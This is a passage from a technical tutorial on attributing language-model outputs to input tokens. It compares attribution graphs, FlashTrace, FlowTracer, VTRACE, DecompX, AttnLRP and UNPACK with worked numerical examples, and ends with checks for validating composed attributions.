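The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. In a chain of ten nodes that each get 10% of their input from an error node and the rest from the previous node, completeness is 90%, but only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the credit reaches the embedding. A low replacement score may therefore mean either that the features are poor or that the prompt requires many steps.

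Neither score shows that the model computes its answer the way the graph represents it. The graph reproduces the model's output exactly on its prompt, but only because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the graph and the model may still use different mechanisms. Testing this requires interventions.

The scores also don't reflect anything that the graph holds fixed. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", but "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends. Because the graph holds the attention weights fixed, it has no edge for that effect, and the missing edge lowers neither score.

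### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output, keep the top nodes that together account for a chosen fraction of the total influence, and then prune the edges in a similar way. With their default settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

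Influence is a better criterion than edge weight, because a strong edge into an irrelevant node doesn't matter. The credit passing along an edge is the edge's share times the influence of the node it enters. In the example, the edge from the embedding to the feature carries 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 on the direct edge to the output.

Pruning works badly when many similar nodes share the credit. If the single feature in the example were split into 60 near-identical features with an influence of 0.01 each, a cut-off of 0.02 would delete them all, although 60% of the output's credit passes through them. Keeping nodes up to a cumulative total of influence would retain some of the 60 and drop others that are just as influential. Merging similar features into one node before pruning would avoid both problems.

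Rescaling after pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. If an analyst deletes the error node and rescales the feature's remaining input to 1, the embedding's influence and the replacement score both rise to 1. Both scores should therefore use shares from before the deletion, or count the deleted share as unexplained.

### What unsigned edges hide

Many different raw weights could produce the shares in the example. Suppose the feature adds 3 to the output and the embedding's direct edge subtracts 2, which gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the embedding also adds 3 to the feature and the error node adds 1 to it, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

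The output's net input is 3 − 2 = 1. The embedding supplies −2 + 3 × 0.75 = 0.25 of that, and the error node supplies 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The replacement score is 85% even though three quarters of the net input comes from the error node.

Absolute values are still a sensible choice for pruning, because a node that suppresses the answer belongs in the explanation and signed shares become unstable when large inputs nearly cancel. But an influence of 0.85 measures the share of absolute path weight that starts at the embedding, not how much the embedding raised the logit. To find out whether the embedding raised or lowered the logit, an analyst has to check the signed edges of the pruned graph.

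### Following credit through generated reasoning

Paths of different lengths also arise when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each generated token can draw on any earlier token, whether in the prompt or in the model's own output, so edges in a graph whose nodes are tokens can skip any number of positions.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how written reasoning affects attribution. They had Qwen-3 8B retrieve several facts from a long text and attributed its answers with AttnLRP, a form of LRP for transformers. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was long. The proportion of relevant prompt tokens that scored in the top tenth fell from 26% to under 10%.

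The remedy is to pass the credit given to the reasoning back to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this with a row-stochastic graph, adding up the contributions along its paths. The tracing has to stop at the prompt, because if the prompt tokens' incoming weights also summed to 1, all the credit would continue back to the first token, as it does in rollout under a causal mask.

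The small example below compares this with three methods from 2026. The prompt has two tokens, p and q. The model writes two reasoning tokens, r and s, and then the answer, z. The direct shares are as follows.

| | from p | from q | from r | from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **receiver r** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **receiver s** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **receiver z** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Token p contributes 0.2 to the answer directly and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 through r and s, for a total of 0.52. Token q contributes 0.4 through s alone and 0.08 through r and s, for a total of 0.48.

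### FlashTrace

FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, follows the credit in hops between whole spans of text. In the first hop, it scores every earlier token's contribution to the answer and normalises the scores to sum to 1. Let $\rho_0$ be the share that falls on the reasoning tokens. In the next hop, the reasoning becomes the target, with each of its tokens weighted by the score it has just received. The scores are again normalised to sum to 1. With $w^{(k)}$ for the scores that hop $k$ gives the prompt tokens, the result is

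$$w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

If this continues until no credit is left on the reasoning, the total is 1. Pan and colleagues stop after one recursive hop in their main experiments, arguing that one step often resolves the dependencies. In the example, the first hop gives p 0.2 and leaves 0.8 on s. The second hop, which is the first recursive one, splits that 0.8 equally between q and r. This leaves p with 0.2, q with 0.4 and r with 0.4, so q ranks above p although p has slightly more influence over all paths. A second recursive hop would pass on the 0.4 left on r and put p ahead of q.

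The method is fast because it treats a span as one target. It adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the span and applies ALTI's L1 comparison to the sum. Each source contributes the same transformed vector to every receiver, scaled by a different attention weight, so the method can add the weights first and process each source's vector only once. For a target of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest earlier method. But the sum can lose information. If two reasoning tokens had states (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their sum would be zero and no source could score above zero. Complete cancellation is unlikely, since token states tend to point in similar directions.

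Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On questions that need several reasoning steps, the detailed version took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72, but it was slightly better at finding the tokens whose removal makes the response less likely (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better). *DeltaTrace* reports that its newer method, which passes signed slopes back through the model instead of hopping between spans, finds the relevant passage in long texts more often than FlashTrace, with recall 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher.

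### FlowTracer

FlowTracer normalises what each token sends instead of what it receives. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, designed it to decide which generated tokens deserve extra weight in reinforcement learning. The edges are attention weights averaged over all heads and the middle third of the layers. Write $W_{ik}$ for the edge from token $i$ to a later token $k$. Working back from the answer, where $h = 1$, FlowTracer computes how strongly each token reaches the answer and then rescales the edges:

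$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

The rescaled edge weights leaving a token sum to 1, because the numerators add up to $h(i)$. An edge to a token with no path to the answer gets weight zero, because $h(k)$ is zero. FlowTracer then starts an equal amount of flow at every prompt token and measures how much passes through each later token. Like the full path sum, it includes paths of every length.

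In the example, $h$ is 0.52 for p and 0.48 for q, the same as their influence over all paths. The rescaling then removes this difference, so p and q each send 0.5 to the answer, as they would even if $h$ were 0.99 for one and 0.01 for the other. This does no harm in the intended use, where the flows of interest are those through r and s, 0.39 and 0.81. It matters more when somebody uses FlowTracer to rank prompt tokens, as Yuan and colleagues do in their comparison of methods, because prompt tokens then differ only in the flow that started at other prompt tokens and passed through them.

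In Qwen3-4B's solutions to school maths problems, most of the flow passed through punctuation, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names. Some of these hubs may be artefacts of using raw attention weights, because punctuation can receive a lot of attention even when the vectors it contributes are short. But blocking attention to high-flow tokens changed answers more often than blocking attention to random tokens.

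Ranking tokens by flow was more useful than using the flow values directly. When Dong and colleagues gave the top 40% of tokens 1.5 times the normal weight in training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, against 37.1% with equal weights. Weighting each token by its flow reduced the average to 28.7%, because a few tokens carry much of the flow and so dominated the training.

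### VTRACE

VTRACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues for models that reason about images, scores an edge by how well the source's vector aligns with what attention adds to the receiver. Before the comparison, it subtracts the average vector of all image tokens from each image token, and does the same for the text of the prompt. This removes what the tokens of one kind have in common. It sets negative alignments to zero, averages the rest over the layers and divides the whole matrix by its largest entry. With $\hat W$ for the result, the path sum is

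$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I.$$

A value of $\gamma$ below 1 would discount longer paths, but the default is 1. Yuan and colleagues also summed paths over the edge scores of Information Flow Routes, and the best $\gamma$ there was about 0.5. The right discount therefore seems to depend on how the edges are scored.

The table compares how the four methods normalise and which paths they count. It uses the shares from the example for all four, although the real methods also differ in how they score edges.

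| Method | Normalisation | Paths counted | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and Ewetz | each receiver's inputs sum to 1 | all | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| FlashTrace | each hop's scores sum to 1 | at most two hops by default | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| FlowTracer | each source's outputs sum to 1 | all that reach the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| VTRACE | largest entry is 1 | all | 0.88 | 0.78 |

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why counting all the paths can matter. The relevant evidence in a photograph was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through several words of the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct scores ranked the patch with the cap 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

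FlashTrace, FlowTracer and VTRACE all merge the layers into a single score for each pair of tokens, which creates paths that the model can't use. Suppose token q draws on token p only in layer 20, and token r draws on q only in layer 5. Then r receives q's state after layer 4, which contains nothing that layer 20 added, but the merged graph still has a path from p through q to r. The problem is smaller for generated tokens because the model feeds each one back in at the first layer. A late-layer influence on the choice of a token can therefore reach every layer of the positions that follow.

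### Why dividing by the largest entry doesn't limit the sum

VTRACE's scores for p and q add up to 1.66, and in longer texts the total can grow without limit. If a text has 12 tokens and every edge from an earlier token to a later one has the value 1, a path from the first token to the last can include or skip each of the ten tokens in between, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths. Each path has a strength of 1, so the total is 1,024. With 130 tokens, the total is $2^{128}$, which is too large for the standard 32-bit floating-point format.

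If each receiver's inputs summed to 1 instead, the first token's influence on the last would be exactly 1, and the direct edge would supply 1/11, or 9%, of it. In the unnormalised sum, the direct edge supplies only 1 part in 1,024 because there are so many long paths.

A discount slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The sum in this example becomes $\gamma(1+\gamma)^{10}$, which is about 29 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.26 for $\gamma = 0.1$. Each additional token multiplies the sum by $1+\gamma$.

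Most real edges are far weaker than the largest one, but long texts have many of them. If every edge among 1,000 tokens has 0.5% of the largest value, the last token's direct scores add up to about 5, and its sum over all paths is about 145.

Dividing by the largest row sum instead of the largest entry would prevent the growth. Each receiver's inputs would then sum to at most 1, and no token's influence on another could exceed 1. But the receivers' totals would still be unequal, which causes distortions. Dividing each row by its own sum removes both problems.

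Yuan and colleagues partly correct for position in another way. They multiply a token's path sum to the answer by 1 plus the total strength of all paths that reach the token. In the 12-token example, the first token has a path sum of 1,024 to the last one and no incoming paths. The eleventh has a path sum of 1 and an incoming total of 1,023. Both get a score of 1,024, as does every token between them, which is reasonable when all the edges are equal. The correction doesn't reduce the weight of long paths relative to short ones.

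That weight affects the paper's finding that the image receives more of the answer's credit when longer paths are included. Its share was 0.7% with direct edges alone, 1.6% with paths of up to two edges, 6.2% with paths of up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that tracing only a few hops misses visual evidence. Some increase is expected with any normalisation, because longer paths carry credit from the reasoning back to the input. But the size of the increase also depends on the largest entry, because a single unusually strong edge weakens long paths more than short ones.

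VTRACE uses masking, rather than the path sum, to set the final split between image and text. It measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the image, the prompt text or both are masked, and splits the joint fall between image and text using Shapley values. If the log-probability falls by 2 with the image masked, by 5 with the text masked and by 6 with both masked, the image's share is (2 + 6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 of the 6, or 25%. VTRACE then rescales the image scores to match that share, which leaves the order of the patches unchanged.

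## Propagating vectors or relevance instead of score matrices

Rollout, attention flow and the path sums over tokens all reduce each token's contribution to another to a single number before combining steps. Suppose input token a contributes to a final state by two routes, adding the vector (3, 0) through one intermediate position and (−2, 0) through another. Token b contributes (0, 2) by a single route.

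| Input token | Vectors that arrive | Sum of their lengths | Length of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 0) and (−2, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| b | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Adding lengths assigns 71% of the credit to a, but a supplied only the 1 in the final state (1, 2). Norm-based scores account for cancellation between heads in the same layer, but not for this case, where the two routes run through different positions and meet only in the final state.

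A vector's length also doesn't show which parts of a state the next layer uses. Suppose the state at some position is (4, 1), with (4, 0) from *a* and (0, 1) from *b*. Measured by length, *a* contributes 80% of that state. If the next layer's value matrix keeps only the second entry, its output comes entirely from *b*, but multiplying the score matrices still gives *a* 80% of the credit.

### DecompX

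The direct remedy is to keep the vectors apart until the end. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split every state into one vector for each input token $s$:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_s h_{i\leftarrow s}^{(\ell)}.$$

At the input, the whole embedding at position $i$ belongs to token $i$. Each attention block then moves the parts around with the model's own weights. Before normalisation and leaving out biases, the part of receiver $i$ that comes from $s$ becomes

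$$h_{i\leftarrow s} + \sum_r \sum_j a^r_{ij}\, W^r_{OV}\, h_{j\leftarrow s}.$$

The sum over $j$ adds the contributions from $s$ through every position, so the vectors (3, 0) and (−2, 0) above add up to (1, 0) before any length is computed.

Layer normalisation divides every part by the standard deviation of the complete state, as in the norm-based scores. The MLP needs an approximation because its activation function is nonlinear. For each entry, DecompX divides the function's output by its input and multiplies every token's part by that slope. In the earlier example, where the function replaces negative numbers with zero, two tokens contributed 3 and −2. The input and output are both 1, so the slope is 1, and the parts stay at 3 and −2 and still add up to the true output.

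GELU, the smoother function in BERT, turns an input of 1 into 0.84, so contributions of 3 and −2 become 2.52 and −1.68. The ratio of GELU's output to its input always lies between 0 and 1, so this step can't enlarge any contribution, but it can hide a token's influence. With ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs, contributions of 2 and −3 sum to −1, so the output and the ratio are both 0. Both tokens then receive zero attribution, although removing the second would raise the output to 2.

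The learned biases belong to no token, but without them the parts don't add up to the state. DecompX divides each bias vector $b$ among the tokens with the weights

$$\omega_s = \frac{|b\cdot z_s|}{\sum_k |b\cdot z_k|},$$

where $z_s$ is the token's part just before the bias comes in. Long parts that lie along the same line as the bias get most of it. For a bias of (1, 0) and parts of (3, 0) and (−1, 4), the dot products are 3 and −1, so the bias splits 75 to 25. The second part gets its quarter although it points partly away from the bias. This is a convention, and Modarressi and colleagues found that leaving the biases out hardly changed how well the scores ranked tokens. The biases matter more for the sign and size of the scores, because with them the tokens' amounts sum exactly to the model's output.

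The last step passes the parts of the classification token's final state through the classifier, which the method splits in the same way as an MLP. Each class score is then a sum of positive and negative amounts, one for each input token. In the example row where a and b contributed (0, 1) and (0, −1) to c, both parts sit at the same position, so every later step treats them alike. Apart from their shares of the biases, one would raise each class score by as much as the other lowered it. Taking the length of each part at the end would lose these opposite signs again.

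An ablation in the same paper suggests that most of DecompX's advantage comes from this last step. The metric is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-ranked tokens are masked, so a larger fall is better.

| Dataset | GlobEnc with the MLP added, composed by rollout | DecompX, scored by length without the classifier | Full DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.326 | 0.288 | 0.627 |
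| MNLI (inference) | 0.533 | 0.591 | 0.703 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.354 | 0.380 | 0.453 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.406 | 0.435 | 0.612 |

Propagating vectors without using the classifier does modestly better than rollout on three datasets and worse on the fourth. Including the classifier improves the results far more. Similarly, most of ALTI-Logit's improvement came from splitting the logit.

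Modarressi and colleagues give no timings for DecompX, but its computation can be estimated. A text of 122 tokens in BERT-base has 122 states per layer, and DecompX replaces them with 122 × 122 = 14,884 vectors, all of which must pass through the attention matrices and the MLP. That takes roughly as much computation as running the model 122 more times. Inside the MLP, where each vector has 3,072 entries, the vectors contain about 46 million numbers in total. The team lacked the resources to apply DecompX to GPT-2 or T5. Ferreira and colleagues, who needed attributions at every training step, used rollout and gradient times input during training and kept DecompX and ALTI for the analysis afterwards.

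### Relevance propagation as a product of normalised matrices

Much of this work is unnecessary for explaining a single output. Once the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes are fixed, the network is linear apart from its biases, so an analyst can work back from one logit to all the inputs at once. Similarly, a single row of rollout can be computed without the full matrix product.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards in this way, neuron by neuron. It starts with the output's value as the total credit, or relevance. If neuron $j$ computes $\sum_i W_{ji}x_i$, the basic rule passes its relevance $R_j$ back in proportion to the contributions:

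$$R_i = \sum_j N_{ji} R_j, \qquad N_{ji} = \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{\sum_k W_{jk}x_k}.$$

Every row of $N$ sums to 1, so the total relevance stays the same, and applying the rule layer after layer multiplies the matrices $N$ together. Their rows stand for neurons instead of tokens, and the matrices don't need to be stored. At the end, summing the relevance of all the entries of a token's embedding gives the token's score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the whole family of methods as a backward recursion that routes credit from each neuron to its inputs. The methods differ only in the proportions they assign to each input.

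The entries of $N$ are signed shares, so they keep suppression but become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

### Where a small denominator makes credit explode

If b contributes −0.99 instead of −1 to the second entry of the attention output at c in the worked row, that entry becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A credit of 1 arriving there then gives 100 to a and −99 to b. The usual safeguard adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the magnitude of the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the credits become 50 and −49.5, and half of the total is lost.

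An entry this small can receive enough credit to cause the explosion only if a rule above it gives neurons credit out of proportion to their values. If every rule keeps credit proportional to value, an entry of 0.01 with a slope of 2 has a credit of only 0.02. Dividing by 0.01 then assigns 2 to a and −1.98 to b, which are their contributions times the slope.

Early rules for attention propagated relevance back through the softmax. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) approximates the softmax by a linear function plus a constant and shares the constant equally among the inputs. If three attention scores are all close to zero and the approximation is taken at zero, the three weights are about a third each and come almost entirely from the constant, so each score gets about a third of the relevance. If one of those scores is 0.01,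 the sum of query-key products of 5 and −4.99, then dividing its third in proportion to the products gives them about 167 and −166.

Chefer and colleagues prove that applying the standard rule to both factors of a matrix product gives each the full credit, which doubles the total. The normalisation in their 2020 rule also prevents this doubling.

### AttnLRP and the version with fixed attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for each operation in a transformer:

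- Linear layers use the basic rule with a small $\varepsilon$. Their biases absorb some of the credit.
- An activation function passes all its credit to its single input. This has the same effect as DecompX's slope.
- Layer normalisation passes the credit through unchanged, treating the divisor as a constant.
- In the product of attention weights and value vectors, each factor gets half.
- The softmax uses its local slope, and a constant absorbs the rest.

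Making a state vector longer barely changes its normalised version, so the slope in the direction of the state is almost zero. An ordinary linear approximation would therefore assign over 99% of the credit to the constant term, a problem the normalisation rule avoids.

For the product, write $O_{ip}$ for entry $p$ of a head's output at receiver $i$ and $V_{jp}$ for the same entry of source $j$'s value vector. The rules are

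$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{ip}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ has the sign of $O_{ip}$. The factor of 2 prevents the doubling. The half that goes to the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the scores $z_{ij}$:

$$R(z_{ij}) = z_{ij}\Big(R(a_{ij}) - a_{ij}\sum_k R(a_{ik})\Big).$$

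From there, the product rule splits it again between queries and keys.

For attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first weight receives a credit of 1 and the others receive none, the scores receive credits of 0.67, −0.24 and 0. The second score's credit is negative because raising that score would draw attention away from the first source. The three credits sum to about 0.42, and the other 0.58 goes to the constant term. Achtibat and colleagues count the constant as an extra input, so the total credit is conserved, but the input tokens together no longer account for the whole output. They accept this because most earlier ways of assigning all the credit to the inputs can be numerically unstable.

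The simpler version, CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. All the credit goes to the value vectors, and queries and keys get none:

$$R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}V_{jp}}{O_{ip}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{ip}).$$

If DecompX leaves out the biases and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, this version gives every input token the same amount as DecompX, because both multiply the token's embedding by the slopes of the same frozen network. This also requires the rule for activation functions given above. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations left that rule out of the MLP. Their results can therefore differ.

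Holding attention weights fixed ignores the tokens that determine where a head attends. AttnLRP includes them, but its equal split of credit between attention weights and values is an assumption about how much they matter. In a causal model, the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, regardless of its query and key. AttnLRP still assigns half of the credit to that weight, and the softmax constant absorbs all of that half. More generally, a path that runs only through value vectors gets half as much credit per attention step as under CP-LRP, so after five steps it has 3% of the CP-LRP amount.

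The split of credit also depends on how a program groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three factors credits of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero would remove all 24. The paper also tests a small image classifier trained with attention but no softmax, which can compute the same function in either order. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax in ordinary attention rules out this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model.

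The starting value for relevance propagation also matters. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. Starting from a raw logit therefore distributes a large negative number that gives no information about the predicted word, since adding a constant to all the logits changes no probability. AttnLRP ranked the tokens usefully in only 6% of their examples when it started from the raw logit. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary fixes this, as does explaining the difference between two logits.

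### Walking back over heads and MLPs

The model's components, its attention heads and MLPs, are a level of analysis between whole tokens and single neurons. A state is the sum of the embedding and the vectors the components have added to it, so an analyst can divide the state's credit among these vectors and trace each one back through the model.

Information Flow Routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, scores those vectors with ALTI's clipped L1 comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that the scores don't depend on which word the model predicts. In their test on sentences with names, the method gave a name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting an unrelated one.

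The vectors still need to be added first, even when the score compares directions. In the example at the start of this section, the sum is (1, 2), at L1 distance 3 from zero. The vectors from a, (3, 0) and (−2, 0), are at distances 4 and 5 from that sum, so both score zero and b gets all the credit. Adding a's vectors first gives (1, 0), and a then gets a third of the credit.

UNPACK, the signed method of Chen and colleagues, first credits each component with the amount it adds to the predicted word's centred logit. It then repeats two stages until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

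In stage 1, a component divides its credit among the vectors it combined, which are the weighted vectors from the source positions for a head and the vectors its neurons write for an MLP. Each vector's share is proportional to its dot product with a direction $d$, divided by the floored denominator described earlier. At the top, $d$ is the direction that raises the predicted word's logit. Further down, it is the vector the attention block or MLP wrote.

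In the worked row, attention delivers (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.5, 0) to c. If the logit's direction is (1, 1), the dot products are 1, −1 and 0.5. Their sum is 0.5 and the floor is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, so the shares are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25. Further down the walk, $d$ is (0.5, 0), so token c gets all the credit. Vectors that cancel, like the first two here, therefore keep their credit only at the top of the walk.

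Dividing credit according to what the block wrote, rather than by attention weight, also limits the credit given to attention sinks. On 50 prompts with a repeated name, dividing credit by attention weight gave the beginning-of-text marker 29% of the positive credit and ranked it first on 32% of prompts. UNPACK's rule reduced the marker's share to 19% and never ranked it first.

Stage 2 asks which earlier components built the entry that now holds the credit. For a head, the credit splits into three equal branches:

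| Branch | How UNPACK scores an earlier component | Where the walk continues |
|---|---|---|
| Key | its part of the source's key, multiplied by the receiver's query | source |
| Query | its part of the receiver's query, multiplied by the source's key | receiver |
| Value | its part of the source's value vector, multiplied by the whole value vector | source |

Each branch divides its third in proportion to these scores. An MLP has only one branch, which traces each neuron's input back to the components that supplied it.

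UNPACK needs a floor because it splits credit equally among the three branches. With attention scores of 0, −5 and −5, the first source gets 99% of the attention weight, although the key scores of the components behind it sum to zero. Without the floor, the key branch would divide its third of a large credit by zero. The equal split is as much a convention as AttnLRP's split into halves. Even a head that always attends to the previous token sends a third of its credit along the query branch to the receiver's own position. The paper tests another rule for stage 1 but no other split among the branches.

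The branches show how one head influences another. In GPT-2 small, earlier intervention experiments had shown that the heads which suppress a repeated name act on the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. When Chen and colleagues started the walk at the copying heads and followed the query branch, a suppressing head had a median rank of 1 and appeared in every walk. Through the key branch, the median rank was 10 and a suppressing head appeared in 48% of the walks. These rankings leave out the lowest layer, whose heads get large credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats.

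### When the extra work pays

| Method | What it returns | Work beyond one run of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, one row | shares for one state | about $n^2$ multiplications per layer |
| ALTI | a matrix of shares for each layer | $n^2$ vectors per layer |
| DecompX | a vector for every input token in every state | about $n$ more runs |
| AttnLRP or CP-LRP | signed credit for one output | about one backward pass |
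| UNPACK | signed credit and named routes | grows with the square of the number of layers |

For one prediction in a long text, relevance propagation takes less computation than building ALTI's matrices, but it takes more programming. Each new type of layer needs a new rule, and image models need a different rule for linear layers to reduce noise, which has a parameter to tune. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce this work by attaching rules to the elementary operations that automatic differentiation already records, so that each type of layer doesn't need its own.

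DecompX is worth the extra computation when somebody needs the contributions to many outputs of a short text, since relevance propagation has to start again for each output. It also suits questions about the states themselves, such as whether two tokens' contributions cancel. For only scoring tokens for one logit, CP-LRP gives practically the same answer with far less computation. UNPACK suits questions about which head influenced which, and through what. Its token scores are exact, but its list of named routes leaves out credits below a threshold and may miss weak routes in deep models.

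A matrix product gives a reasonable rough picture of how tokens mix across a whole network when the goal isn't to explain a particular output. It becomes risky where contributions cancel, as they partly do in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. An analyst who wants to use matrices on a large collection can first run CP-LRP on a few dozen of its texts. If both methods rank the same tokens highest, the cancellations probably don't affect the ranking much. If they disagree, the analyst can often use the sign of the relevance scores to find tokens that worked against the prediction but still received credit in the matrix product.

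## Validating composed attributions

A composed matrix can be wrong because the code multiplied the layers incorrectly, or because the scores don't match what the model does. Arithmetic mistakes are easy to find, so it makes sense to rule them out before testing the scores against the model.

### Checking the arithmetic

Row sums are the usual check, but they catch less than one might expect. Three different calculations in the running example all give c a row that sums to 1:

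| Calculation | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise each layer, then multiply with layer 2 on the left | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Normalise each layer, then multiply with layer 1 on the left | 0.575 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Multiply the raw tables, then divide by the row sum | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Only the calculation at the top is correct. Checking each layer's row sums before multiplying catches the error of using the raw tables, whose first-layer rows sum to 4, 20 and 4. It doesn't catch matrices multiplied in the wrong order, because each matrix is fine by itself. The copying example from earlier catches that error, because only the correct order gives c the row (1, 0, 0).

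A more general test compares the product with a list of all the paths. With three tokens and three layers, only nine paths lead from an input token to a final state, so a simple loop can add up the strengths of these paths. If the matrices are random, this test is very likely to catch a mistake in the product. Under a causal mask, every entry above the diagonal must also be exactly zero, and a non-zero value there usually means that someone transposed a matrix.

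Methods that explain a logit can also be checked by summing the credits of the input tokens, which should equal that logit. Part of the total may be missing for a known reason, such as biases, a softmax constant or a soft floor absorbing it. The size of the gap is still worth reporting, because a forgotten component would also leave one.

### Comparing the parts with the whole layer

A matrix can pass all these checks and still leave out part of the model. One way to detect such an omission is to score the parts of a layer separately, compose the scores, and compare the result with a score for the whole layer. Suzuki and colleagues did this for BERT-base with LIG, their method based on integrated gradients.

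They split each layer at the outputs of its attention heads. For every head, they moved all the token states in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, in steps (typically 32), and measured how much each token contributed to the change in the head's output. They then did the same for the rest of the layer, with the head outputs as the inputs. Let $S^{h}_{ij}$ be the share of source $j$ in the output of head $h$ at receiver $i$, and $M_{ih}$ the share of that head in the receiver's new state. The composed score is

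$$\hat c_{ij} = \sum_h M_{ih}\, S^{h}_{ij}.$$

If a head supplies 30% of the new state and draws half of its output from token *a*, then token *a* contributes 15% of the new state through that head. The reference for checking composed attributions is a third calculation, which applies integrated gradients to the whole layer at once.

How well the two agreed depended mostly on the baseline for the whole layer. The table gives the average L2 distance for the best composed setting with each baseline.

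| Baseline for the whole-layer score | Distance |
|---|---|
| Every token starts as a copy of the receiver's state | 0.214 |
| Every token starts at zero | 0.769 |
| Copies of the receiver's state, with the receiver's own score filled in afterwards | 0.784 |

Moving 15% of the credit from one token to another would produce a distance of 0.214, and moving 54% would produce a distance of 0.769. Distances for different baselines can't be ranked against each other.

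The formulas suggest that the gap comes from the residual connection. When every token starts as a copy of the receiver's state, the receiver's own state never changes, so its own score is zero in both calculations and only the other tokens affect the comparison. With a zero baseline, the receiver's own score counts, and the whole-layer calculation includes what the residual connection carries over. The composed score omits this contribution because Suzuki and colleagues hold the residual input fixed in the second half of the layer. Most of a BERT state comes from the same token's previous state, so this omission could easily produce a large distance. The paper doesn't break the distance down by token, so this explanation is untested.

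Using zero or the head outputs from the start of the attention path as the baseline for the second half of the layer changed the distance by about 0.001 at most. The attention baseline had a larger effect. For example, filling in the receiver's own score only on the composed side raised the distance from 0.214 to 0.239.

Suzuki and colleagues report only normalised scores, so the experiment can't show whether normalisation brings the parts closer to the whole. They list just the three best of many baseline combinations for each reference, so 0.214 is a best case. Close agreement wouldn't prove that the whole-layer score is right, because both sides use integrated gradients along straight lines, which can pass through states that no real text produces.

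### Deleting and restoring tokens

To compare scores with the model's behaviour, researchers usually remove input tokens in order of their scores. The basic protocol has six steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of the output to be explained.
2. Rank the input tokens by their scores.
3. Replace the highest-ranked token with a neutral filler, keep all positions as they were, and record the probability again. Continue down the ranking until every token is gone.
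4. Repeat from the full text, starting with the lowest-ranked token.
5. Subtract the area under the curve from step 3 from the area under the curve from step 4. The larger the difference, the better the ranking.
6. Do the same with a random ranking, which should score about zero.

Here is the protocol applied to the running example, with invented probabilities for a word that the model predicts after c:

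| Tokens replaced | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

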